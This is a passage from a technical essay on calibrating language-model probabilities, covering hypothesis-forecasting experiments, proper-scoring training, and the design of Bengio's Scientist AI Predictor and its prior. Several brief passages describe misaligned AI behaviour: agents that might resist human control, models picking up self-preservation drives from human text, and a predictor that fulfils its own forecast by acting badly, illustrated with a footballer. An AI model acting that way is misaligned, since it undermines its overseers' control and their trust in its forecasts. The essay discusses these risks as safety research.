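To test whether the training generalizes, the researchers trained the classifier on two collections and tested it on the third. They split the Brier score into calibration and *resolution*, which measures how much the share of supported hypotheses differs between the model's high and low forecasts. The last two columns give the share of the full training gain that remained.

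| Collection left out | Brier score, Qwen3 | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| DepMap | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Most of the calibration gain carried over, but essentially none of the resolution gain did (the 10% for Tahoe is within the margin of error). The transferred model beat a constant forecast of 0.5 only on DepMap.

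Even the calibration result is less encouraging than it looks, because half the hypotheses in each of the three collections were true. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the transfer. A model that learned only to keep its forecasts near 0.5 would be well calibrated on any collection where half the hypotheses are true, just as Anna's constant 0.7 was on her ten hypotheses. A field where one hypothesis in fifty is true would be a harder test.

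Mule and colleagues trained small models to pick the better of two AI research ideas and found some transfer to areas outside language processing. Their best model beat GPT-5 on the original task, 77% to 61%. But it outputs a choice rather than a probability, so its success doesn't show that probabilities would transfer.

### The starting checkpoint

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a tuned model, although its name doesn't show it. According to Qwen (2025), the developers first trained it to imitate answers from larger Qwen models. They then had it write its own answers and trained it to bring its token probabilities closer to those of a larger tuned model. In the same report, they evaluate a separate checkpoint called Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

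Igoe and colleagues did not test that checkpoint or any other base model, so the low probabilities and the overreaction are findings about tuned models, and the study can't show whether tuning caused them. Training the same classifier from the base checkpoint would help test this, and it would be fairly simple because the classifier doesn't need to follow instructions. Training with a proper scoring rule would probably remove most of the difference in calibration between the base and tuned starting points. A difference might remain in the forecasts made without evidence, which depend most on what the model had learned before this training.

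Even Qwen's base checkpoint would not be a pure base model, because its developers used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of synthetic pretraining text, some of it instructions and questions with answers.

### Training on news events

The same approach works on news events, again starting from a tuned model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions, such as whether US inflation would reach 4% in a given report. The model was given only news from before a cutoff date, and the outcomes came from later articles. They compared five strictly proper rewards, each of which is in theory highest on average when the model reports its honest probability. The table gives results on 965 new questions for the model as released and for the versions trained with the two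 best-known rewards.

| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Trained on the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |

Training with a log-score reward more than halved the model's calibration error but improved ranking only a little. A reward that puts most weight on forecasts near 0.5 improved calibration much less, leaving the expected calibration error at 0.095. Turtel and colleagues left out the KL penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point, because with the penalty the best-scoring forecast would be a compromise between the model's actual probability estimate and the starting model's forecast.

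An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that the gains extend beyond questions generated by the training pipeline. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), log-score training lowered Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written Metaculus questions.

In the gpt-oss experiment, 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the released model. In EDB-Bio, where half the hypotheses were true, training raised the average forecast. Both kinds of training seem to have taught the models the share of true answers in their question sets, which a scientist with a new theory usually doesn't know.

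### Underconfident here, overconfident elsewhere

Tuned models were overconfident on most of the exam questions but underconfident on EDB-Bio, partly because the two results use "confidence" differently. A model that gives a probability of 0.1 to claims that are true 40% of the time is underconfident in the claims but overconfident that they are false. The census study measured confidence in whichever answer the model preferred, so such a model would be overconfident by that measure.

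The share of true statements explains more. The tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested gave exam options an average rating of at least 34%, which was too high because only a quarter of the options were correct. An average of 34% would be too low on EDB-Bio. A model that doesn't adjust its ratings to the share of true statements can therefore rate statements too high on one dataset and too low on another.

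SciPredict, which tests how well models predict the results of recent experiments, shows a different kind of overconfidence, because the models rated answers they had just given. Sehwag and colleagues found that models often rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, even though few of those answers were right. A judge model found false certainty in 44% of the wrong answers. SciPredict's open-ended questions can also be answered wrongly in many more ways than a yes-or-no question about a hypothesis.

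The models' confidence on SciPredict also stayed roughly the same when they were given background facts chosen by experts, even though these facts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. But in EDB-Bio, the models reacted too strongly to new results. Those results often clearly supported or contradicted one claim, whereas a background fact may help a model find the answer without making any one answer look more certain.

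The models were more accurate on SciPredict questions that human experts had rated as predictable without running the experiment. A scientist could therefore use an expert's predictability rating to decide how much weight to give a model's forecast.

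## The Scientist AI Predictor and the prior it would need

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals and might come to resist human control. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would work out how well different theories explain its data and answer questions with probabilities. Ibis0 learned to forecast three kinds of biological measurement, but Scientist AI would need probabilities for theories of every kind, including untested ones.

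### A prior that favors short theories

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, and gives each a posterior probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. Suppose theory A has a posterior of 0.6 and implies a 90% chance that a drug works, while theory B has a posterior of 0.4 and implies a 20% chance. The answer is $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2=0.62$. When two theories fit the data equally well, ordinary training may settle on one of them, and a model that had settled on A would answer 0.9.

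The prior in this design depends on how many bits it takes to write a theory down. If theory $T$ needs $L(T)$ bits,

$$P(T)\propto 2^{-L(T)}$$

so each extra bit halves the prior, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor. It gives every theory that one can write down a probability above zero, and it doesn't depend on how popular the theory is.

The prior odds depend on the language in which the theories are written. In a language with a short term for inflammation, the inflammation theory of a disease might take 100 bits and the receptor theory 110, so the prior odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favor of the inflammation theory. In a language that takes another 20 bits to describe inflammation, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favor of the receptor theory. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

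One could even use a base model as the language, because a text with probability $p$ under the model can be compressed to about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The "shortest" theory would then be the one most likely to be written, according to the model, so the prior would again favor familiar theories.

No computer can list all the theories, so a neural network would have to learn to propose the good ones. A theory that the network never proposes has no influence on the answers, even if its prior is fairly high. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory as a hypothesis. This would keep the system from overlooking known theories, but it could still miss undiscovered ones.

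### Why the true theory can't start at zero

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), shows how the prior affects learning. It considers a list of theories that all make different predictions. If the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and the observations are independent, its posterior probability converges to 1. If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to those of the true theory.

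To see how long this takes, compare the true theory $T^*$ with one rival $T$. After $n$ observations $D_n$, the expected logarithm of the odds between them is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(T^*\mid D_n)}{P(T\mid D_n)}\right]=\ln\frac{P(T^*)}{P(T)}+n\,\mathrm{KL}(T^*\,\|\,T)$$

The first term on the right is the starting value set by the prior. The second term grows with each observation, and grows faster when the two theories make different predictions. If the true theory has a prior of zero, the first term is minus infinity, and no amount of data can offset it.

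A very small prior causes a delay instead. Suppose the rival theory predicts that a treatment will help 50% of patients. The table shows how many patients it takes, on average, to bring the odds between the two theories to even.

| Prior odds against the true theory | True theory predicts 70% | True theory predicts 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 17 patients | 1,700 patients |
| 1,000 to 1 | 84 patients | 8,600 patients |
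| 1,000,000 to 1 | 168 patients | 17,300 patients |
| Prior of zero | never | never |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the odds, so each further thousandfold error in the prior adds the same number of patients. That may be tolerable when the theories make very different predictions, but when their predictions differ by two percentage points, a thousandfold error adds more than 8,000 patients.

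Scientific data are seldom independent, since researchers choose each experiment in light of the last. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues repeat a weaker guarantee from earlier work. For any small number $\delta$, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the prior is 0.2, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.01. If the prior is one in a million, that bound drops to one in 20 million. The guarantee limits how much misleading data can lower the true theory's posterior, but it doesn't ensure that the posterior will rise again.

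A low prior for the truth also makes a cautious system less useful. The guardrail in the 2024 paper blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. For the true theory to be among those consulted with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the plausibility cutoff must be below $\delta$ times that theory's prior. The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. With 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, a 95% guarantee needed a cutoff below about 0.00005. When the cutoff was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare.

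Data can't distinguish between theories that make identical predictions. The paper's example is two theories about what a harm detector's signal means. Under one, it means that harm has occurred, and under the other, that harm has been recorded. As long as the detector works, both theories fit every observation equally well, so their odds stay the same as in the prior. A system that learns from text has a similar problem distinguishing "X is true" from "people write X".

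### Recording who claimed what

The 2026 version of the design tackles this problem by changing the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on one component, the Predictor, which receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, the Predictor might return 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, according to *The Case for Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded.

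The Predictor's target is a posterior,

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

where $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The prior $P_0$ covers a vast collection of true-or-false statements and the causal models that connect them. Every causal model must have a prior above zero, as the convergence result requires. Bengio and colleagues want $P_0$ to be "broad and epistemically neutral" and offer a preference for short descriptions as one example.

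Before training, a process called *contextualization* records direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as facts. It records nearly everything else as a *communication act*, which specifies who said something, where and when. For example, the dataset would record that in 2025 the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false. Published theories also count as claims, so the Predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm.

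The truth of each claim becomes a hidden variable. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Suppose X has a prior of 0.2, and a typical laboratory would publish it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. If one laboratory publishes it, the odds that X is true rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 0.60. But the probability that the next laboratory will publish it is only $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.1=0.40$.

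A second, independent report would raise the probability of X to 0.90, but an article that merely copied the first report would leave it at 0.60. One reason to keep each claim's source and date in the record is that the Predictor needs them to tell these cases apart.

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn what is true, and not just what people say, because one fact can explain many claims. If a compound is toxic, that explains laboratory measurements, warnings in several languages and reports from doctors who have never met. A theory that explains each claim separately needs a longer description. Their expectation is plausible where measurements are plentiful. But a popular mistake can also have a short explanation, such as one influential textbook that everybody copied, and then only independent measurements can show which explanation is right.

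The paper presents this expectation as an assumption that researchers should test. They could check, for instance, whether the Predictor's answers about X stay consistent across paraphrases and translations and stay separate from its answers about who said X. The tests would matter most outside mathematics and formal science, where the great majority of the data would be communication acts.

### What this means for base and tuned models

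A base model estimates the 0.40 in the laboratory example, not the 0.60, and the 0.40 alone is not enough to work out the 0.60. If laboratories published X 40% of the time whether or not it was true, the text would be just as predictable but would give no evidence for or against X.

Converting the Predictor's probabilities into next-token probabilities works better than the reverse. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could reproduce next-token probabilities, because "the text continues with this word" is itself a statement that is true or false. In principle, then, the Predictor would provide a base model's probabilities for text as well as probabilities for factual claims.

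Both papers also warn that a model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. The 2025 paper still doesn't classify a model trained only on human text as goal-directed, although a user can prompt it to act as if it had goals.

Approval-trained models conflict with the design more directly. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards or selects a Predictor for the consequences of giving its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer asked to predict Brazil's World Cup result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a loss and then playing badly. RLHF breaks the rule because it rewards answers for their effect on human judges or a model of them. As the reward formula showed, approval changes the probabilities just as evidence would. The rule also covers choosing between finished checkpoints, so a developer couldn't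 release whichever version users liked best.

Forecasts scored against a fixed set of past results can't affect those results, so the proper scoring used for Ibis0 is much closer to what the rule allows. Ibis0 still wouldn't qualify as a Predictor, because it started from a tuned model that had learned from ordinary text.

An existing model could enter the design either as the starting weights for training or as the prior itself. The papers give different answers for the two roles:

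- **Starting weights:** The 2025 paper plans to fine-tune an existing frontier model in the short term, to build a guardrail quickly, and to train from scratch in the long term. The 2026 paper states that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. It allows experiments that do start from one, as a way to gather evidence about the approach.
- **Prior:** None of the three papers names a pretrained model as the prior. The 2024 paper comes closest, mentioning in its open problems that a pretrained model can hold prior knowledge. The 2026 paper leaves the exact form of $P_0$ open.

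LawZero's overview doesn't address either role, and none of these sources recommends a base or a tuned model over the other for the short-term guardrail.

The Predictor's starting weights are separate from its prior, and in theory they don't affect its final answers, because the training objective has a single best solution, the posterior $P_n$. In practice, training stops before reaching that solution, and whatever influence the starting weights still have acts as an extra prior that nobody chose. Starting from a pretrained model would also complicate the safety argument, which relies on dangerous Predictors being rare among the networks that training could start from. This is more plausible for random networks than for networks that have already learned to imitate people.

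### From phrases to scientific states

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes a way to get probabilities from existing models that is unconnected with Scientist AI. It uses a *semantic map* to convert the probabilities of phrases into probabilities of scientific states, such as competing diagnoses or hypotheses.

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording that adds no information, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their total is 0.60 each time. The map first adds the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning. A second step, fitted to other cases, converts the totals into probabilities of the patient's possible states. In Dixon's example, the 0.60 for urgent language becomes 0.51 for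 the urgent state.

The second step is the main difference from the work on calibration by meaning, which used a group's share of the answers directly as the model's confidence. Dixon treats that share as a measurement that might need correcting.

To build and test such a map, a researcher needs:

- a list of possible states, and of phrases for each one, fixed in advance, with a category for replies that fit none of them
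- the model's token probabilities, from which to calculate the probability of each whole phrase
- cases for which the correct posterior is known from a separate probability model, some of them kept back for testing
- several wordings of the same evidence, to check that the result doesn't depend on the wording

Dixon tested the method on two language models, using text compiled from Federal Reserve economic data and simulations with known exact posteriors. The phrase probabilities were more informative than the probabilities the models wrote when asked for one. The map recovered the right posteriors on new simulated cases and was largely stable when the wording changed, although the order of the evidence still affected the results.

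Known posteriors are the hardest requirement to meet for an open theory. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rules and can calculate the posteriors. Nobody can do that for rival theories of depression, and if they could, they wouldn't need the map. A researcher would have to fit the map on simulated or settled problems and hope that it also worked on open ones. Like rescaling, the map also can't recover differences between cases that were lost when a model's probabilities collapsed.

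### An honest predictor with a bad prior

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports the posterior without regard to the effects of its answer. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad, the data are too few or the set of theories is wrong. They also set aside the case where someone deliberately chooses a prior or dataset that leads to harmful predictions. Their safety theorem concerns Predictors whose errors combine to cause a particular harm, and doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

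Their accuracy argument has a similar limit. They conclude that with enough computing power, the Predictor will rarely give a high probability when the posterior probability is not high. At one setting, for example, an answer above 0.95 counts as a failure if the posterior is below 0.90. This criterion compares answers with the posterior rather than the truth, so a Predictor that repeats the posterior's errors passes.

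In the treatment example, suppose the prior odds were a million to one against the true theory, which predicts that 70% of patients will benefit. After 84 patients, the odds against it would typically still be about 1,000 to 1. A perfect Predictor would therefore give the false theory a probability of 99.9%. With prior odds of 1,000 to 1, the same 84 patients would have made the two theories about equally probable. More computing power wouldn't help, because it only brings the Predictor closer to the same posterior.
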